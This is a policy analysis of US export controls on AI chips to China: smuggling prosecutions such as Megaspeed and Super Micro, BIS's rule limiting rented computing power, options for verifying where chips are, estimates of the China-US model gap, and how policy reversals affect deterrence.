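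The US government has confirmed much less. In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that Singapore's investigation is also continuing.

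On November 23 BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, so they now need a license for anything covered by US export rules. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed says its business was lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, and China calls the claim that she is a spy "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

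### Prosecutions and other cases

According to the joint statement, 17 defendants have been charged in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The table compares the main publicly known cases, including one in Singapore and one that is based on financial filings.

| Case | Allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, a US server maker | Staff diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, and at least $510 million of them reached China | US charges against three men in March 2026, including a co-founder |
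| Hao Global, a Texas company | It smuggled 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Aperia, a Singapore cloud company | Its chief executive ran a smuggling operation involving about 10,000 chips | He has pleaded not guilty in Singapore |
| Moonshot AI, a Chinese model developer | It rents banned Nvidia servers inside China | The company disputes the filings |

The Hao Global case is the best established but also one of the smallest. The Justice Department announced it as part of Operation Gatekeeper on December 8, 2025. The Wire China (2026) notes that Trump's approval of H200 sales to China the same day overshadowed the news.

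In the Super Micro case, a Bangkok company reportedly received the $2.5 billion of servers. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand had only a few hundred. The buyer's supposed use for them was therefore doubtful even before anyone traced them. In most of these cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business could explain and got them. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) found in September that purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia were still bringing restricted chips into China.

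### What Nvidia knew

Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. But at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, he told the chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to server makers. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China.

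Huang changed his account of Megaspeed within two days. On December 1 he told House committees in writing that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". His Senate statement says only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that a later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the new wording. Huang also dropped a sentence saying he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws, but after the hearing the company said he had "made clear NVIDIA's compliance with export control laws". A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

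The wording matters because a chip company is generally liable for what happens after a resale only if it had "knowledge" that the buyer intended to divert the chips. But under BIS guidance, a seller must ask questions when a transaction has warning signs, and may not deliberately avoid finding out. What the government told Nvidia, and when, is therefore important evidence. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company.

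### The limit on rented computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long held that renting out computing power is not an export, so in November 2026 it restricted the supply of chips to data centers that rent to Chinese companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

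A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Dividing by each chip's TPP gives the limit in chips:

- about 760 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832), or 95 servers with eight chips each
- about 220 B300s (12,000,000 ÷ 54,000), or three racks with 72 chips each

This is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import each year without a license, and far too little to train a leading model. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which leading developers had already reached by 2025. The chips could still train small models, adapt existing ones or serve a modest number of users.

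BIS adds up the computing power at "linked" data centers, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by dividing one large cluster among several buildings. Unlinked sites each have their own limit, but using them helps an operator less with training, where the chips must work together, than with running finished models.

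The rule also applies when a data center changes customers. If an operator bought chips for a Malaysian bank and later offers them to a Chinese developer in volumes above the limit, it needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

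The rule still leaves one gap because it applies only to exports and transfers abroad. SemiAnalysis points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

#### Early effects and objections

Suppliers reacted within two weeks. Nanos and colleagues collected reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Some operators that rent to Chinese companies are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips, and banks have frozen lending to such projects. Some of the reaction is due to the new license requirement for the countries themselves, which took effect the same day. The reaction shows that suppliers are frightened, but it does not yet show that Chinese companies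 have lost much computing power, since existing customers have until February.

Lawyers who advise the industry object most to BIS's treatment of existing contracts. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's assertions about the legality of past deployments "significant but contestable". A data center company that relied on BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 could reasonably have thought its Chinese customers raised no licensing question. Morrison Foerster also identifies the limit and the method of adding up linked sites as matters for public comment, and considers the scope of the 90-day clause unclear. BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first, as Johnson reports, so companies could raise these problems only after it was in force.

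### Can BIS check?

BIS has little money for this work. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for the agency in fiscal 2027, more than twice the $191 million it received in fiscal 2024. That request, which would pay for enforcing every kind of export control, is about 4 percent of the $11 billion trade in servers that SemiAnalysis found for a single year. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judge that even the larger budget would not fully close the gap, and that BIS also has outdated technology. They therefore favor checks that exporters or accredited private auditors could do, although no accreditation system exists yet.

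They rated ten methods that could be ready in about a year:

| Method | What it checks | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Location | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Location | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
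| Video tours directed by an auditor | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return chips | Location | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timing a chip's replies | Location | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Stricter customer screening | User | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of that screening | User | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
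| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of what cloud companies provide to customers | Use | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Only the timing method combines high effectiveness with little intrusion. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the response takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. If a chip meant for Singapore is in Beijing, it can't respond to a server in Singapore that quickly. The method doesn't work before chips are switched on, while they are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a smuggler would most likely divert them.

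Inspectors can discover that chips never arrived, but visits are expensive and inspectors can be deceived. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and look for tampered labels. They would use timing for routine checks and send inspectors when something looks wrong.

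None of the location checks would detect illegal renting, because the chips stay where they are allowed to be. BIS would need to know who uses a data center and how much to detect it, so audits of cloud companies are the most relevant method for the November rule. These audits are new, and the researchers rate their effectiveness as only medium. The ratings are expert judgments, not results from field trials.

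Nvidia has a location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 and promised in November 2026 to use more widely. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it. The tool is voluntary, and buyers who plan to move the chips have the most reason to refuse it.

### Two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for exported advanced chips. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote access itself. BIS currently has to regulate it by treating a data center's change of customers as a kind of chip transfer, which lawyers may contest.

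Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, and SemiAnalysis still listed it as pending on December 4. Hanson reports that Congress might attach some export control proposals to the annual defense bill at the end of the year.

### Complying with rules that keep changing

Data centers operate for many years and their rental contracts often run for several, but the chip rules have changed much faster. When an operator signed a Chinese tenant in early 2025, a worldwide license requirement was due to take effect in May. BIS then dropped the requirement in practice, and Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear afterward which parts of the Diffusion Rule were still valid. Eighteen months later, the operator learned that it needed a license to keep its tenant.

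Careful companies respond to this uncertainty by refusing business that may be legal, as suppliers in Southeast Asia have been doing since November. Less careful ones can choose the most convenient reading of an unclear rule and, if investigated, argue that they honestly misunderstood it. That argument is strongest when the case depends on what the company knew, as it does for suppliers under the November rule, and is of little use to someone accused of showing inspectors fake servers. Frequent rule changes therefore weaken compliance most among subsidiaries and rental companies, for whom the limits of legal business have changed, and much less among outright smugglers, who have always known that what they do is illegal.

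## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but they seem to limit how much AI Chinese companies can run more than they limit the quality of the companies' best models. Chinese companies can use perhaps an eighth of the world's AI computing power, and at least one leading developer has had to turn new customers away. Yet on general tests in December 2026, China's best downloadable model was only about three months behind the best American ones. It is uncertain how much of either gap the controls caused, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them.

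### China's share of computing power

Estimates of China's share of AI computing power differ mainly because analysts count different things. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen over time. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent. China's share is larger when measured by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself.

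ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts rented and smuggled chips. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst started from demand for computing power in China and got almost the same number. The two compared results only after finishing, but the second analyst admits to a lot of guesswork and warns that both estimates could be wrong.

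China's individual data centers are also much smaller. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### How far behind are the best models?

Most comparisons use open-weight models, whose developers publish the models' internal numbers, or weights, so that anyone can download and run them. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, while leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer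 Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The top-scoring model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On that date, the company was only about 52 days behind.

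Other tests mostly show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers several skills, including hacking and interpreting photographs of furniture assembly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own hacking results. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public tests with eight whose questions are kept private.

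| Test | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
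| Private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Developers can prepare for public tests or accidentally train on the questions, which probably explains part of the longer lag on private tests. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights, so a poor hacking score for that model might reflect caution rather than a lack of chips. Epoch AI's October figure is for another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

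A lag of a few months is weak evidence that the controls work. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's index, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3, although no export control limits Amazon's chip supply. The lag also hasn't clearly grown as the controls tightened. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The average lag in Epoch AI's data rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

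### What Chinese developers say about chips

DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper, as McGuire notes. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave details at a closed investor meeting in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript was genuine. DeepSeek suspended a funding round after the leak, according to *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026).

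Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. He said it was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and trying to catch up with a twentieth of the computing power, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that his estimate was 6 to 18 months and that he blamed the gap on limited computing power, not talent.

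Liang's figure of 20,000 chips is close to an outside estimate. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites an early 2025 count by SemiAnalysis of at least 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 each of the H100, H800 and A100. Together they are equivalent to about 28,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or 85 times Liang's figure. His "one-twentieth" may cover only the chips used for research and training, since OpenAI also needs chips to serve its customers.

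Liang was talking to investors, so he had a reason to blame a problem money could help solve. But his remarks were not intended for the public or American officials, which makes them better evidence than a press release. He was also fairly optimistic about Chinese chips, saying that their software was no longer a problem and that production capacity was the bottleneck. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install would provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents on paper, four times what Liang said the company had.

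Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Popular American models can also overwhelm their developers' servers, so this episode alone doesn't prove that the controls were responsible. But it does show that a Chinese developer can have a model close to the best and still be unable to serve everyone who wants it.

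### How a large computing gap can leave a small model gap

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimates that the computing power available for AI grows 4.6-fold a year and that better methods make it go three times as far. Together, these make effective computing power grow 13.8-fold a year. Suppose a rival uses equally good methods and grows at the same rate, but always has *g* times less computing power. It reaches each level later by

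lag in years = ln(*g*) / ln(13.8)

A sevenfold gap, about the ratio between the American and Chinese shares since 2022, gives a lag of nine months. A twentyfold gap gives 14 months, which is within Liang's range. Each doubling of the gap adds only about three months. The formula is crude because it assumes that only computing power and methods determine how good a model is. But it shows why a country with a small fraction of the chips need not be many years behind.

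Most of the measured lags are shorter than nine months, so other things are probably helping Chinese developers.

There is strong evidence that Chinese AI developers rely on foreign chips. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Around a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024. Smuggled and rented chips now provide almost half of the computing power that Chinese companies use. ChinaTalk's total already includes these chips, so they explain why the computing gap isn't larger, but not why the model gap is smaller than the formula predicts.

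Some Chinese companies also appear to have trained models on Chinese chips. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that Zhipu AI has released one. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the food-delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

**Efficient methods.** DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. On 20,000 H800s, the run would take less than six days. The $5.6 million leaves out failed experiments and the cost of owning the chips, which SemiAnalysis put at $1.63 billion for the servers alone. But the methods are real, and Western researchers have reproduced some of the results. American developers can copy anything DeepSeek publishes, so efficiency narrows their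 lead only while Chinese developers have better methods or use them better.

A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, and it helps followers more than leaders. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in the controls and "large-scale distillation attacks" on American companies. But Anthropic has a commercial interest, so its statement isn't enough to establish how much distillation contributed.

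**Concentration on leading models.** Developers of the most advanced models probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. A country with fewer chips could put a larger share of them into its best models. DeepSeek's small stock of chips suggests that China had not concentrated its supply on its best-known developer.

Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached a given score with private models before releasing a model that did. If American developers typically had a model for three months before release and Chinese developers released theirs immediately, a 93-day lag between public releases would mean a true lag of about six months. Chinese developers also work on models before releasing them, so only the difference between the two delays affects the gap. The true gap could be much wider than the public one, but nobody outside the laboratories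 can measure it.

Test scores may also exaggerate how useful Chinese models are. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, finds closed models more robust and generally more useful than open ones with similar scores, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. But he is also surprised that the closed models' lead did not grow, given how much more computing power their developers had.

### Who spends more on data centers?

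According to McGuire, American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors in late 2025. Goldman Sachs projected that the ratio would reach nine by 2027, with Chinese spending staying largely flat. For AI chips alone, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts American spending in 2025 at about four times Chinese spending. These comparisons may understate Chinese companies' spending on AI, because renting chips abroad is an operating cost rather than an investment in data centers.

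McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get enough chips. But China's six leading AI firms also have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Low revenue could limit their spending even if they could buy any chip on the market.

Recent orders support McGuire's explanation, at least for the biggest companies. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than $35 billion of Nvidia's RTX cards in 2026. Companies short of money would not place orders that large. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot depend more on investors and may be short of both money and chips.

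### China without controls

Nvidia's sales before 2022 are an imperfect guide to what China would have bought without controls. Nvidia then earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China, according to McGuire, far above China's recent share of AI computing power. But that revenue included gaming chips, and American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones after 2022 even without controls, because they had more customers willing to pay for AI.

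Timing also makes the effect of the controls hard to judge. CSIS argues that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 largely reflected the delayed effect of flawed first controls, since Nvidia could legally sell China the H800 until the autumn of 2023. Companies can use such chips for years, so models released in 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence of how well the later limits worked. By 2026, rented chips had also made up for some of what Chinese companies could not buy.

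AI Futures Project used prices to estimate the effect of the controls, and tentatively concluded that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60 percent more than it would without them. A fixed budget would then buy 62.5 percent (1 / 1.6) as much computing power as it otherwise could. If American companies spend four times as much and don't pay this premium, they get 6.4 times (4 × 1.6) as much new computing power.

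On these numbers, lifting the controls would shrink the American advantage to fourfold, so most of it would remain. By the formula above, the 60 percent penalty delays China by only about two months. But the estimate assumes the controls don't affect how much companies spend. If McGuire is right that Chinese companies would spend far more with access to the chips, the effect is larger. For instance, if they would have spent twice as much without the controls, the American advantage would have been only twofold, and the delay caused by the controls would be about five months.

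Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, looks at future policy. It compares computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including rented chips, under two scenarios:

| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
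| Washington stops smuggling and unregulated rentals, and withdraws H200 licenses | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12, which would add about three months to the lag by the formula above. After that, China's own chip production matters more and more. These modeled scenarios depend on their assumptions and can't confirm that past controls worked. Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy between the two.

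### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Some critics argue that the controls backfired. The Cipher Brief presents one version of this argument, that Chinese companies were forced to find workarounds and are "rapidly decoupling AI progress from sheer hardware volume".

DeepSeek's work supports the claim. Many of its improvements are well suited to chips with slow links, like the H800. Its engineers would have had less reason to work around slow links if they could have bought H100s. Liang also told investors that research on chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem step by step, takes few chips and depends mostly on ideas.

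Much of the efficiency would probably have come without the controls. Developers everywhere were already making their methods about three times as efficient each year, and CSIS found DeepSeek's gains consistent with that trend. American companies had independently discovered some of the same techniques but had not published them. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had spent years getting the most out of its computers before the controls began.

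Chip scarcity helped China overall only if it improved methods by more than enough to offset the lost computing power. If the controls reduced computing power by a factor of 1.6, and methods improve threefold a year, Chinese developers would need methods about five months ahead of where they would otherwise have been to make up the loss. That is possible. But the required gain is larger if the controls also discouraged investment, and American developers benefit from any improvement that Chinese developers publish. DeepSeek is trying to get many more chips, which suggests that efficiency does not replace them.

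### Running models instead of training them

As more people use AI and AI agents work for longer on each task, developers need more chips to run finished models. A chip shortage therefore becomes more noticeable, even if a developer has one excellent model.

The newest hardware is also especially good at running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and fast links between chips, so measures of raw computing power alone may understate what China loses when it can't buy the latest systems. China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory adds to that loss.

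Other features of running models weaken the controls. An operator can divide users among many separate groups of older or slower chips, but splitting a single large training run that way is much harder. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models. When Moonshot releases a model's weights, companies abroad can run it on their own chips, so the model can spread even while Moonshot is turning customers away.

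Bresnick notes that several military uses of AI, especially recognizing objects in images, do not necessarily require advanced chips. DeepSeek's models, which the company trains on American hardware, also appear repeatedly in Chinese military procurement documents. Once a model's weights are public, the military can use it without having helped train it.

A shortage of chips for running models could still slow the development of new ones. Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, which would favor companies that can serve more users. AI systems are also doing more of the work of building their successors, and a laboratory with more chips can run more of these systems at once. Rhodium Group describes an unresolved disagreement over whether this automation will give the leader a decisive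 advantage or have only gradual effects. If the advantage is decisive, China's shortage of computing power could matter much more than a three-month lag on today's tests suggests.

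## Do policy reversals weaken deterrence?

The reversals have probably weakened deterrence of Beijing more than deterrence of companies. Chinese officials have seen the United States reopen sales of a restricted chip, and suspend another export control, while it was trying to get rare earths from China. Exporters and data center operators still react quickly when BIS threatens them. There is little evidence that the reversals have encouraged smuggling.

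### Whom the controls should deter

BIS wants smugglers to give up and ordinary exporters to check their customers before they ship. It also wants foreign server makers, cloud companies and banks to refuse to help Chinese buyers evade the rules. A smuggler risks prison, while a Malaysian data center operator mainly risks losing its supply of Nvidia chips.

The US government also wants to keep China from retaliating against the controls and from using AI in hostile ways. The controls do little to deter hostile uses, because the US has not publicly offered China chips in return for good conduct.

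### What makes a threat work

Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of criminology research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concluded that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if the other side believes it can avoid punishment by complying. If those who comply are punished anyway, or if violators do just as well, there is no reason to obey.

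For a company that cares only about money, the condition is simple. A fine deters an illegal sale if

chance of punishment × fine > profit from the sale

Epoch AI assumed that about 25 percent of chip smuggling becomes public. At that rate, even if every public case ended in a fine, the fine would have to be more than four times the profit to make smuggling unprofitable on average. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for illegal sales to Huawei. BIS said this was more than twice Seagate's profit on those sales. A company with a one-in-four chance of being fined twice its profit would still keep half the profit on average.

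The law lets BIS impose higher civil fines, up to twice the value of the sale. For a reseller with a 20 percent profit margin, the maximum fine is ten times the profit, which would deter the reseller if the chance of punishment were above 10 percent. Criminal violations can also bring up to 20 years in prison. But only 17 people have been charged over chip smuggling under the Trump administration, so many smugglers may think their own risk is below 10 percent.

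Deterrence depends on the risk that smugglers perceive. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*, McGuire says of military deterrence that an adversary's perception of your capabilities matters more than the capabilities themselves. A policy reversal in Washington could make a smuggler think that the government cares less about catching him, even though it does not make him harder to catch.

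Scholars disagree about how much a government's past wavering damages its later threats. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's current power and interests, not by its record. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that countries that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. Both studies concern military conflict, so they are only a loose guide to trade in chips.

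Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that governments expecting more conflict with each other are reluctant to give in to sanctions, because a concession now would weaken them in the next dispute. On this reasoning, Beijing would resist American pressure even if Washington never reversed its policy.

### Buying before a ban and waiting for its end

Buyers who expect a ban have a reason to stock up. The best evidence is the 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Samsung supplied to Chinese companies in the month before the December 2024 control took full effect. They were enough for 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which together would have the computing power of about 665,000 H100s. That is three-quarters of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

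Chinese companies also rushed to buy Nvidia's H20. American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants to ban all advanced chip sales to China, cites $16 billion of H20 orders in the first quarter of 2025 in *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*. Members of Congress were calling for a ban on the chip at the time, although the success of DeepSeek's models had also raised demand. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter in which the April restriction took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It therefore probably never delivered most of the $16 billion in orders.

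The difference was that BIS gave memory buyers four weeks' notice, while the H20 restriction applied at once. Sudden bans limit stockpiling, but they also punish companies that have followed the rules, such as Nvidia in the H20 case. Makers of chipmaking machines may have benefited from a longer rush to stockpile. According to American Compass, 70 percent of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines in 2024 went to China. Some of those buyers feared new limits, but China was also building many factories for ordinary chips.

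Buyers who expect tighter limits can stockpile before a ban even if policy never reverses, but a reversal gives them another chance to buy. American Compass reports that Chinese companies ordered 700,000 H20s after Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025. On paper, these would have provided about 105,000 H100-equivalents if Beijing had not discouraged the purchases.

The July orders also suggest that many companies had waited for the H20 instead of switching to Huawei. Suppose moving a company's software to Huawei's chips costs $100 million, and going without Nvidia's chips costs it $10 million a month. Switching saves money only if the ban lasts more than ten months. The H20 restriction lasted three months, so a company that waited would have saved $70 million.

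This kind of waiting partly helps the United States, because it keeps Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. But Chinese officials conclude from the same events that relying on a supplier that could suddenly stop selling puts the whole country at risk, even if each company would rather wait. That would explain why Chinese firms kept ordering American chips in 2025 and 2026 while their government kept blocking them.

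### How companies respond to changing rules

Frequent changes can reward companies for ignoring a new rule. The clearest case is BIS's affiliates rule of September 2025. BIS keeps a blacklist of foreign companies, but the list doesn't normally cover their subsidiaries, which are separate legal persons. A blacklisted company can therefore found a new firm and buy through it. The affiliates rule extended the restrictions to any firm at least 50 percent owned by listed companies.

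The rule required exporters to find out who owned their customers, often from incomplete Chinese records. BIS suspended it about six weeks later. A company that had paid for ownership data and turned away customers had lost money and business, while a competitor that had done nothing was no worse off. Nobody appears to have measured how many companies now wait before they comply, but after two such reversals, including the AI Diffusion Rule, waiting is a reasonable strategy.

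Reversals also make lobbying more attractive. Smith and Burack describe how Jensen Huang lobbied at the White House before the H20 reversal, and went back when the Commerce Department was slow to issue the licenses. If one meeting with the president can reopen a market worth billions of dollars, chip companies have a strong incentive to seek one.

Companies have still taken the restrictions seriously. Suppliers reportedly stopped deliveries to Southeast Asia soon after the November 2026 rule. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its tracking software, though no law yet obliged it to do so (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress was investigating Nvidia at the time, which probably frightened the company more than any rule on chip performance.

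Uncertainty can thus make a legitimate company more careful than a clear rule would, because a firm that does not know where the limit is, or where it will be next year, stays well away from it. Similarly, many European banks still refused Iranian business after the United States eased sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal. President Trump restored the sanctions in 2018, and the French oil company Total gave up a large gas project in Iran. The banks' caution had been wise, but it also meant that Iran got less from the deal than it had expected. A target government that has seen this will give less in return for the next promise of relief.

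Smugglers respond mainly to prices and the risk of arrest. Scarcity raises prices, which makes smuggling more profitable. Relaxing a limit can reduce smuggling because a buyer with a license does not need a smuggler. The H200 policy could have had this effect if Beijing had let in more chips.

The number of prosecutions can't show whether the reversals made smuggling worse, because it also depends on how hard investigators look. Slow enforcement is a more obvious weakness than changes in policy. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but a federal indictment alleging that the company helped divert AI technology to China appears only in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, December 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

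### Bargaining over rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used to make strong magnets for electric motors and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, so it can hurt American industry about as quickly as chip controls hurt Chinese AI companies.

China restricted mineral exports in retaliation before Trump's reversals began. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Beijing announced that it would in principle stop exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. American chip policy had been tightening steadily for two years by then, so a consistent policy did not deter retaliation either.

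In April 2025, China responded to new American tariffs by requiring licenses to export seven rare earths. A shortage of magnets followed, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 reversal to renewed magnet sales. Ten days after BIS issued the affiliates rule, China announced much wider controls. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that these controls covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, an approach the United States had long used for chips. The November 2025 truce suspended both the affiliates rule and the wider Chinese controls for a year.

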